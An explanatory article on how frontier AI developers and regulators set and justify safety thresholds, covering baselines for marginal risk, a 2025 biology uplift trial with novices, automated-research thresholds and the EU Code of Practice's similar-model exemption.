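# How AI safety thresholds are justified by precedent

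## What a safety threshold is and two ways to justify one

A safety threshold is a stated point at which an AI model needs stronger safeguards, or at which its developer may no longer train, use or release it. Current thresholds apply to the most advanced large general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Most of them concern a few extreme harms: biological and chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research. Developers publish their thresholds in policies generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

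A developer can justify the threshold in such a policy with a calculation that starts from the amount of harm it is willing to tolerate. Far more often, developers justify the threshold by comparison with an earlier model, a rival's model, the tools people had in some past year, or the practice of another industry.

### How a threshold works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the industry's account of the procedure. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers first work out how someone might cause a catastrophe with a model's help (threat modelling) and identify the abilities the model would need. They then test for those abilities. If the model has them, it has crossed a first threshold, and the developer must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to release the model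 or continue training it. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It is attractive because a company can commit in advance to costly protections without paying for them before the danger exists.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a typical example. A model reaches the first of its two weapons thresholds if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. For models past this threshold, Anthropic promises to block dangerous exchanges with filters, exempt only trusted users, pay outsiders who find ways around the filters, and use security controls. It also recommends that any developer whose model reaches the threshold make a strong argument that individuals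 and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the model.

METR lists three kinds of tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model: trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in which the model tried to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. The trials measured uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a harmful task with a model's help than with other tools. No score on these tests by itself shows that a model would "significantly help". Someone at the company has to decide how much improvement among novices is significant, and much of the threshold's meaning depends on that decision.

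OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI defines Critical capabilities partly by whether they create a real danger that someone could cause severe harm in a wholly new way, with "no ready precedent".

Developers differ in how firmly they commit to act when a model crosses a threshold. Of the twelve frameworks METR surveyed, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Anthropic has since moved away from fixed consequences. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each threshold to a numbered safety level with required protections, but the third version, in force since February 2026, mostly calls for a strong argument that the model is safe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy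 v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that version 3.0 had no gate before release and that Anthropic would judge its own arguments. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's and that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The examples so far are capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do. A risk threshold describes a likelihood and a severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known one from US civil aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

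A risk threshold directly limits how likely people are to come to harm, which is what they care about, but that likelihood is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) attributes aviation's success with risk limits to long records of data and well-understood failures, and frontier AI has neither. A company can test whether a model gives usable laboratory advice, but it cannot yet estimate with much confidence how many attacks a year would follow. The Forum therefore treats capability thresholds as a compromise. They are more closely related to harm than a compute threshold, which measures the computation used in training and not what the model learned, and they are easier to check than an estimate of risk.

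The drawback of this compromise is that a capability is only a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it captures the possibility of harm but often neglects context, such as how many people want to attack and what other obstacles they face. Two models with the same test scores can carry very different risks if one developer serves its model behind filters and the other lets anyone download it.

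### Marginal risk, absolute risk and the baseline

There are also two measures of risk. Absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, which is the situation used for comparison.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a large biological attack in a given year is 1.0 per cent with the tools people already have, and that a new model would raise it to 1.2 per cent. The absolute risk after release is 1.2 per cent and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. A developer that accepts an increase of up to 0.3 points can release the model, but one that accepts a total of no more than 0.5 per cent cannot, because the risk is already above that limit without the model. Now suppose the chance was 0.7 per cent a few years ago, before any capable AI model existed. The increase from that baseline is 0.5 points, so the model fails the 0.3-point test,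 even though it still adds only 0.2 points and the rest came from other sources.

So a marginal figure means little until one knows the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. Ziosi and colleagues find four kinds in use:

- Human performance. One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.
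- The world at an earlier date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives as its example a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The developer's own previous model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), experience with the company's earlier models is one of the grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) is unlikely in the new ones.
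- A competitor's model. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its safeguards when a rival has released a similar model without comparable protection.

Several companies also use whatever is available now as a baseline, which overlaps with the last of these. Microsoft considers what a model adds to current tools and information, including models anyone can download. Meta looks for "net new" outcomes that existing resources, including other frontier models, could not have produced. The field uses the term "marginal risk" inconsistently. The Frontier Model Forum reserves it for comparisons with the present state of the world, which changes over time, and contrasts it with fixed historical standards. Ziosi and colleagues apply it to a difference from any chosen baseline, which is the sense used here. Anthropic defines it more narrowly than either, as an argument that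 its systems' risks are relatively lower when one considers the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

### Derivation and precedent

To derive a threshold, a developer first decides how much risk of harm to accept. In the invented example, it might decide that the total chance of an attack must stay below 1.1 per cent a year. It then estimates how many people attempt attacks, at which step most of them fail, and how much an AI model's help at that step improves their odds. From these estimates it calculates how much help would raise the total from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. The threshold is the test result that corresponds to that amount of help. Each step can be wrong, but critics can inspect each one, and those who think 1.1 per cent is too high can dispute that number directly.

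To justify a threshold by precedent, a developer compares the new model with something people already accept, such as an earlier model or the tools of a past year, and asks whether the new model poses more risk. The developer can test the two side by side, without estimating how much harm is tolerable or how many people attempt attacks. European transport regulation includes a formal version of this idea, the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The reasoning depends on the reference point having been acceptable and the new case resembling it in the ways that matter.

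Real thresholds tend to mix the two justifications. Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimal capabilities a model would need to follow them. Like a derivation, this reasons back from harm, but it starts from a kind of disaster rather than a tolerable frequency of disasters. OpenAI likewise builds a threat model for each danger it tracks, then judges what counts as help by comparison with the tools of 2021. In such cases the threat model determines which capability to watch, but how much of it is too much depends on a comparison or on an adverb such as "significantly".

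Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research relies almost entirely on comparison. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if AI replaces its research staff, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The baseline has two parts: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain overall, then a year at twice the rate brings roughly an 81-fold gain.

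Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed the section with access to an unredacted copy and calculated that the report's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models. Both the dispute over 1.97 and the later announcement concerned the pace of research relative to Anthropic's own past, and neither quantified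 harm.

### Who sets thresholds now

Developers mostly set their own thresholds and revise them often. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Four more revisions led to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, and Zinner still treated it as the governing text in mid-November. The other entries below show the frameworks as METR found them in December 2025.

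| Developer | Framework | Version | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 (as of December 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
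| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Unnumbered (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, advanced autonomy |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Unnumbered (as of December 2025) | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Unnumbered (as of December 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research |

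Governments have begun to require safety thresholds, but they let companies choose the capability levels. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers for each serious danger they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

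Standards bodies supply methods for setting acceptable levels of risk more often than they supply the levels themselves. Under ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard, an organisation sets criteria for acceptable risk before assessing risks, and related standards describe ways to set them. But Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems.

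Some developers now want a public authority to make part of the decision. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The journalist Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the proposal would let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

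## Thresholds measured against the world before advanced AI

A developer can keep its baseline from shifting by tying it to a date, as OpenAI does with 2021 and Anthropic with 2023. It treats that year as the precedent, taking the risk at that time as given and counting only the risk AI has added since. Thresholds for automated AI research similarly use a past rate of progress as their baseline.

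### How researchers measure uplift

To test a model against an uplift threshold, researchers have to choose a task, decide which tools the comparison group may use, measure how well both groups do, and decide how large a difference matters.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that require similar skills. Most published studies have used desk exercises, in which people plan a laboratory procedure or look up information. These are cheap to run, but someone who writes a good plan may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory.

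The comparison group determines the date these thresholds refer to. Anthropic's wording as of May 2025 was unusually specific. Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to a model with what they could do with "2023-level online resources", assuming they had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. Researchers can't give volunteers the internet of 2023, so in practice they give them today's internet and block the AI tools.

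Researchers can then express the result as a ratio or as a difference. Suppose 2 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone and 4 per cent with a model. The model doubles the success rate but adds only two successes per hundred people. If the figures were 40 and 42 per cent, the model would still add two successes per hundred, but the ratio would be only 1.05. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

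The last choice is how much uplift is too much. Anthropic, like other companies, leaves this to judgement. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) reports that every current threshold describes the worrying amount of help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which makes results hard to compare between companies.

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and much safety testing doesn't use them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises current evaluations for relying on fixed question sets, outside annotators and red-teaming (attempts by testers to draw out harmful behaviour). It calls for safety research to measure directly how much more harm a person can do with a model than without one. That test better suits a threshold worded in terms of help to a novice, since a question set measures only the model's knowledge.

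### Six versions of one biological threshold

The Forum's brief lists the biological thresholds of six member companies as they stood in May 2025. Several of these thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Where a company has several levels, the table shows the one closest to the other companies' thresholds.

| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | To do what | Compared with |
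|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | "Material uplift" | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in ability | Cause a mass-casualty event | None stated |
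| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed | Carry out complex chemical and biological work | Research or tools now available |
| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill, such as a person with a technical education | "Meaningful uplift" | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Tools and information now available |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 |

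The Frontier Model Forum calls these thresholds "slight variations on the same core" and sees an emerging consensus in them. The companies fear much the same event, in which a person without expertise makes a weapon with a model's help, but they measure that help against different baselines, as the last column shows. Amazon's comparison group becomes more capable as public AI tools improve, so a new model has to be increasingly capable to count as giving material uplift. OpenAI's comparison group stays fixed in 2021, so the gap between it and new models grows with each generation.

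The two fixed baseline years differ in how much AI help they include. OpenAI's year predates ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. The other baseline includes the best AI models of 2023, and therefore whatever help GPT-4 could give after its release that March. Neither company explains in its threshold wording why the risk in its chosen year was acceptable.

The Forum recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards, because information alone does not provide a laboratory or dangerous materials.

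In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds no longer includes a comparison year. It covers only chemical and biological weapons, and a model meets it only by helping people make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. The earlier text had "or" in place of that "and", so the new threshold is, on its face, harder to reach.

The year 2023 now appears only in a footnote to the threshold for novel weapons, meaning weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a pool of perhaps hundreds of such specialists. This is still a comparison with the past, but testing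 it in a trial would be very hard because researchers would need dozens of such teams, half of them working without AI.

OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the document, much of which dates back to 2023.

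### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on biological uplift comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

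The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to an internet group and 77 to a group that also had large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Before that, all participants took a four-hour course in using LLMs. Both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The LLM group could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, so the trial measured what the models could do without the companies' safeguards. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries above search results.

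The work consisted of five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with an adeno-associated virus, which laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

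Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference means little because so few people succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit.

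Other results favoured the LLM group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a gap just short of statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on all but one, at the end of the DNA assembly task. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for that task, and the novices could not easily tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

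Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that LLM access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval), and an 85.5 per cent probability that LLMs help at all.

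The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### What the trial can settle about a threshold

The thresholds in the table give no number for "significant" uplift, so one company could read 1.42 as a pass and another could read it as a warning. If a developer had announced that it would act when a model tripled novices' chances, the trial would be good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short, because the interval stops at 2.62. If the announced threshold had been a 50 per cent improvement, the trial could not have decided the matter, because the interval extends well to either side of 1.5.

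Statistical significance indicates whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference, not whether the difference is large enough to be dangerous. Because it depends heavily on the size of the trial, even a trivial improvement becomes significant with enough participants, and a dangerous one may fail to reach significance with too few.

This trial turned out to be too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without LLMs and 40.4 per cent with them. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had also expected a large gap, with 12 per cent succeeding without LLMs and 27 per cent with them. The actual rates were far lower. The researchers calculated that, with success rates this low, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the central tasks.

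The pooled model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three central tasks together. Applied to the internet group's success rate of 6.6 per cent, that gives about 8.7 per cent, or about two more successes per hundred people who try. That increase could be tolerable or disastrous, depending on how many people try and how much harm each success does, neither of which a laboratory trial measures.

The trial's conditions also differ from those the thresholds describe. Participants had at most 156 hours, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's 2025 wording had up to a year. More time might have widened the gap between the groups, since people with LLMs more often reached the later steps. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and a real attacker would have to manage without that help. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants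 could set up a working laboratory or complete a real project by themselves. They also advise against treating the result as a worst case. Newer biology tools make fewer errors, people are getting better at using LLMs, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image to a model.

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the trial's last session on 22 August 2025. By then the companies had newer models, so a trial on this scale is too slow to serve as the test before each release. It is more useful for calibrating quicker tests. Models were already outperforming experts on written questions about laboratory work, but they gave novices in the laboratory a modest benefit at most. A developer that treats a high score on such questions as proof of uplift will probably conclude too early that a model has crossed the threshold. That error is on the safe side, but its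 size will change as models and users improve.

For these reasons, the Forum advises developers to judge a threshold on several kinds of evidence together. It admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### Past rates of progress as the yardstick

The worry about automated AI research is that AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Developers therefore compare the speed of their own research with an earlier speed, since there is no equivalent of the novice working in a lab.

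Anthropic has redefined that earlier speed within a few months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) measured progress against the years 2018 to 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified the threshold in April, and version 3.4 does not use calendar years. Under version 3.4, one year must bring as much progress as two years at both the expected rate without AI and the fastest past rate, so in effect the higher rate determines the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company would expect a ninefold gain a year without AI and once sustained a twelvefold gain a year. A single year would then have to bring a 144-fold gain, equal to two years at the faster rate.

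A doubling that automation plausibly caused meets the threshold only if the trend also looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because results do not rise in proportion to effort. A survey in which engineers report working twice as fast would therefore not show that the company had met the threshold.

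OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is based on how much a model helps researchers rather than on the rate of progress. A model reaches it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that quotes this definition, argues that the level is reasonable because models below it are not frightening in this respect. The 2024 baseline is odd, though, given that the same framework uses a 2021 baseline for biology. OpenAI's researchers already had chatbots and coding assistants in 2024, so this baseline includes some of the help that the threshold is supposed to detect.

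Both yardsticks are weaker than the biological trials in one respect, because they rely on a company's estimate of how fast its own research would go without AI. Hong and colleagues could keep AI away from half their participants, but no company will keep it away from half its researchers for a year. The estimate becomes less certain every year, as the last period without significant AI help recedes and computing power, staff and methods all change. Outsiders could at least try to measure progress over a fixed span such as 2018 to 2024, but only Anthropic can fully judge the rate it "would expect". METR's calculation came to 1.97, so a slightly lower estimate of the baseline would have put the company over the threshold.

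Some thresholds require no comparison with the past. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could establish this without estimating what hackers could do in 2021.

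### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) names two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that companies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

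The choice of baseline can reverse a decision, as in the earlier invented example of a model that passed against one baseline and failed against the other. If a company does not say which baseline it used, readers learn almost nothing from its statement that its model adds "little marginal risk."

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises further ambiguities. A developer that includes current AI systems in its baseline must still say whether it means only its competitors' systems or also its own, and whether it counts systems that competitors are expected to release. A company that counts these future systems could excuse its own recklessness by citing the recklessness it expects from its rivals.

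The main argument for a fixed, pre-AI baseline is that it captures accumulated risk. If the baseline moves up with each release, every model can seem to add little risk over the one before while the total becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen fear this outcome from a shift to post-AI baselines. The Forum argues for tying the baseline to a specific year on similar grounds, since with a moving baseline a new model's apparent effect may stay flat or shrink while its actual capabilities become dangerous. A fixed baseline also spares developers from having to estimate total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider it generally sensible to measure what a model adds to a baseline such as a world without AI, because catastrophes are too rare to estimate the total reliably. Their objections are to using competitors' models as the baseline.

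The Forum suspects, however, that a baseline tied to a particular year will prove too inflexible in the long run, because risk changes for reasons unconnected with AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA may screen their customers more strictly, for example, or laboratory equipment may become cheaper. A comparison with 2021 therefore becomes less and less useful to a regulator judging the danger people face now.

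It also becomes hard to measure what people could do before advanced AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, despite the firewalls and the rules. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. But a firewall blocks only the tools. People who have studied and worked with chatbots for years still bring what they learned from them into the laboratory, and they may also have lost some of the habit of searching without them. Researchers who recruited a comparison group in 2030 would measure how people in 2030 manage without their usual tools, rather than what people could do in 2021.

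Historical records can partly establish how much risk existed before advanced AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating the risk that would exist without LLMs from past incidents, case studies and the frequency of earlier attacks, with experts in each field checking the figures. These records stay the same even as people's habits change. They are plentiful for cybercrime but sparse for biological attacks, and there is no earlier period to draw on for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system.

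The strongest practical objection to a fixed baseline is that it stops distinguishing one release from another. Once several public models give novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, every new model of similar ability will also exceed the threshold. This correctly shows that AI has made the world more dangerous, but a developer can't use it to judge whether holding back a particular model would make any difference. A developer can judge that with a post-AI baseline, which is why companies facing competitors find it attractive.

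Because the two baselines answer different questions, a developer can report both the increase in risk since a fixed year and the increase relative to what is available now, and say which one its decision rests on. Alaga and Chen similarly recommend that developers state which baseline they use and be more open about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Someone would still have to define that level, since neither baseline provides it.

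## Judging a new model by an earlier one

The easiest baseline for a developer is its own last model. The company has already tested that model, judged its risks acceptable and watched people use it. If the next model is much the same, the company can use the older one as the reference model, arguing that the earlier judgement also applies to the new model and that repeating every test would reveal little.

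Full testing is slow, which makes this shortcut attractive. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a suitable period for most kinds of evaluation is at least 20 business days, and the 2025 biology trial took eight weeks in the laboratory. A company that releases a new version every few months would struggle to repeat these tests for each one. But developers want new models to be better than old ones, so a rule that accepts a model because it resembles another has to allow some difference. The rule's safety depends on how much difference it allows and which earlier model the company must compare against.

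### When a new model needs a full assessment

Anthropic's older policies used "effective compute" to help decide when a new comprehensive assessment was due. This measure combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so a model trained with twice the computing power, by methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic planned to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since its last comprehensive assessment, and to carry out another if so. The commentator disliked the word "routinely" and wanted a plain promise of a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. A reply written on Anthropic's behalf said that the policy already contained that promise.

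Anthropic counted from the last comprehensive assessment, so a series of small increases in effective compute would eventually require a new one. If each of the next three models had 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have about 4.1 times as much as the last assessed model (1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6). It would pass the fourfold threshold and need a full assessment, even though no single step came close. The six-month limit covered improvements that need little extra computing power, such as better tools.

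The number was harder to defend because nothing links a fourfold increase in effective compute to a particular increase in danger. A model might acquire a dangerous ability after only a threefold increase. To allow for this, the policy as of May 2025 let Anthropic release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Otherwise Anthropic had to put the stronger safeguards in place and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

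Version 3.4 of the policy replaces the fourfold trigger with a regular schedule and Anthropic's own judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For models it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already described. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

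The reporting schedule is an improvement in one respect. Each risk report must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, so at least twice a year Anthropic has to consider total risk as well as the latest change. It must also review decisions it made between reports to use riskier models internally.

The trigger between reports is looser than the old one because "significantly more capable" has no number attached and Anthropic decides when a model qualifies. The point of comparison also moves over time, because a risk analysis in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, counts as a public analysis. Each new card can therefore raise the capability level that the next model has to exceed, even if the card itself relied mostly on comparison with an earlier model. Only the scheduled report would then catch the accumulated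 change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry suggest giving regulators a similar option, in which a developer could submit one safety analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for every release. The boundaries of the category would then matter as much as the analysis. If a developer may keep adding slightly stronger models to the category, the analysis will eventually cover models that nobody considered when writing it.

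### Similar models under the EU's Code

The EU's Code of Practice has a more formal version of this shortcut. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission and the EU's AI Board accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, so its definitions have practical legal weight.

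The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines a "safe reference model" in its second appendix. The status applies to one risk at a time, so a model might serve as a reference for chemical weapons but not for cyberattacks. It has three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, its developer must have completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.
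- The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

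The same appendix sets out when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference:

- After working through the possible risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art.
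- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

The benchmark condition allows the company to disregard "minor increases in capabilities" if they do not materially increase the risk. The appendix does not quantify "minor" or "material", but it does require a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement errors and gaps in what the company knows about the reference model.

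A model that meets these conditions frees its developer from several duties, most of which concern outside scrutiny.

| Duty under the Code | When a similar model removes it |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Published summary of the report on the model | The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer |
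| Published summary of the company's safety framework | All the company's models qualify |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | The model qualifies for every risk the company identified |

If the new model did not qualify as similar to an earlier one, independent evaluators would get access after release to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must still identify the risks of a model that does qualify, run the light-weight benchmarks, and send the AI Office a report explaining why it qualifies. Independent evaluators may never get to test that explanation, and the public may never read it.

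Suppose a company fully assesses model A, then releases a slightly more capable model B on the grounds that it is similarly safe. The company now wants to justify model C by comparing it with B. It can do so only if B qualifies as a reference model, which requires B to have completed "the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Elsewhere, the appendix describes models like B as exempted from parts of that process or as having completed reduced versions of them. This suggests that B does not qualify and that the company must compare C with A.

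However, the appendix does not state this directly. A company could reply that B completed every part of the process that applied to it, since the exemption from external evaluation is part of that process. But the chapter requires signatories to interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. That favours the stricter reading, though the AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance.

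The first condition also allows a model that reached the market before 10 July 2025 to serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. The company needs only adequate knowledge of the model and no reasonable grounds to think it unacceptable. This made the change to the new rules easier, but it lets companies judge new models against one whose safety nobody has demonstrated to the AI Office.

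### How small increases add up

For illustration, suppose a rule lets each release carry up to 10 per cent more risk than the one before. If the original model's risk is *R*, the first successor may reach 1.1*R*, the second 1.1 × 1.1*R*, and the *n*th 1.1ⁿ*R*. If the rule instead compared every release with the original, the limit would stay at 1.1*R*.

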